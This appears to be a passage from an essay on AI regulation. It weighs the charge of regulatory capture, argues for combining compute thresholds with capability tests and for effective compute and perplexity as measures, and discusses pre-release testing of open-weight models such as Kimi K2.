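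Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. The suspicion has a real basis, since a leading company can withstand audits and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller rival. But the waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and lawmakers could exempt small developers, as the American state laws partly do through their revenue tests. The charge also applies at least as well to the present arrangement, in which the industry writes the thresholds itself. Industry influences the NRC too, but the agency has to publish its numbers, so GAO and others can dispute them.

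### Compute first, capability second

Several writers would combine compute and capability thresholds, using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to choose the safeguards. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common first measure for finding models that need more oversight, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum tier, and would use tests of dangerous abilities to determine most of the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. This order makes sense because a developer knows a model's compute before its capabilities, which are more closely tied to harm.

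The weakness is that a dangerous model has to be caught twice. Suppose a compute threshold picks out 90 percent of dangerous models, and the tests then recognize 80 percent of those. If the errors are independent, the share caught is:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

If either signal were enough by itself to trigger safeguards, the share would be much higher:

1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98

These percentages are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two designs. The second design requires someone to test every model, however small, and puts safeguards on many large models that don't need them. A compromise that requires less testing is to set a low compute threshold, make the first tests simple, and use other evidence to include models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, which could supply some of that evidence. The EU already has the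 legal power to move a smaller model into its top tier.

The first filter also has to keep up with better algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this by requiring a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after training. With the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's own example, a fourfold increase would take:

log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months

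The current policy instead requires a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Effective compute would be a better legal threshold than raw compute because it wouldn't become more lenient as algorithms improved. But regulators would need an agreed way to measure that improvement.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity as one possible measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from the site ai-today, reports that the company wants developers to agree on a series of limits and to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. Perplexity, alongside other tests, would help determine when a model had reached a limit. An inspector with access to a model could measure its perplexity directly, which is impossible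 with training compute. Developers would all have to use the same text, and none of the models could have seen it in training. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains from tools or from more time to reason, and no particular score corresponds to an injury, so it would improve the first filter but couldn't replace the second.

Tests also have to come before publication for models that anyone can download. Kimi K2 would have fallen below a first filter set at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, but not below one set at 10²³. Moonshot published the model's files, so if a test after release had revealed a dangerous ability, no one would have had a way to contain it.
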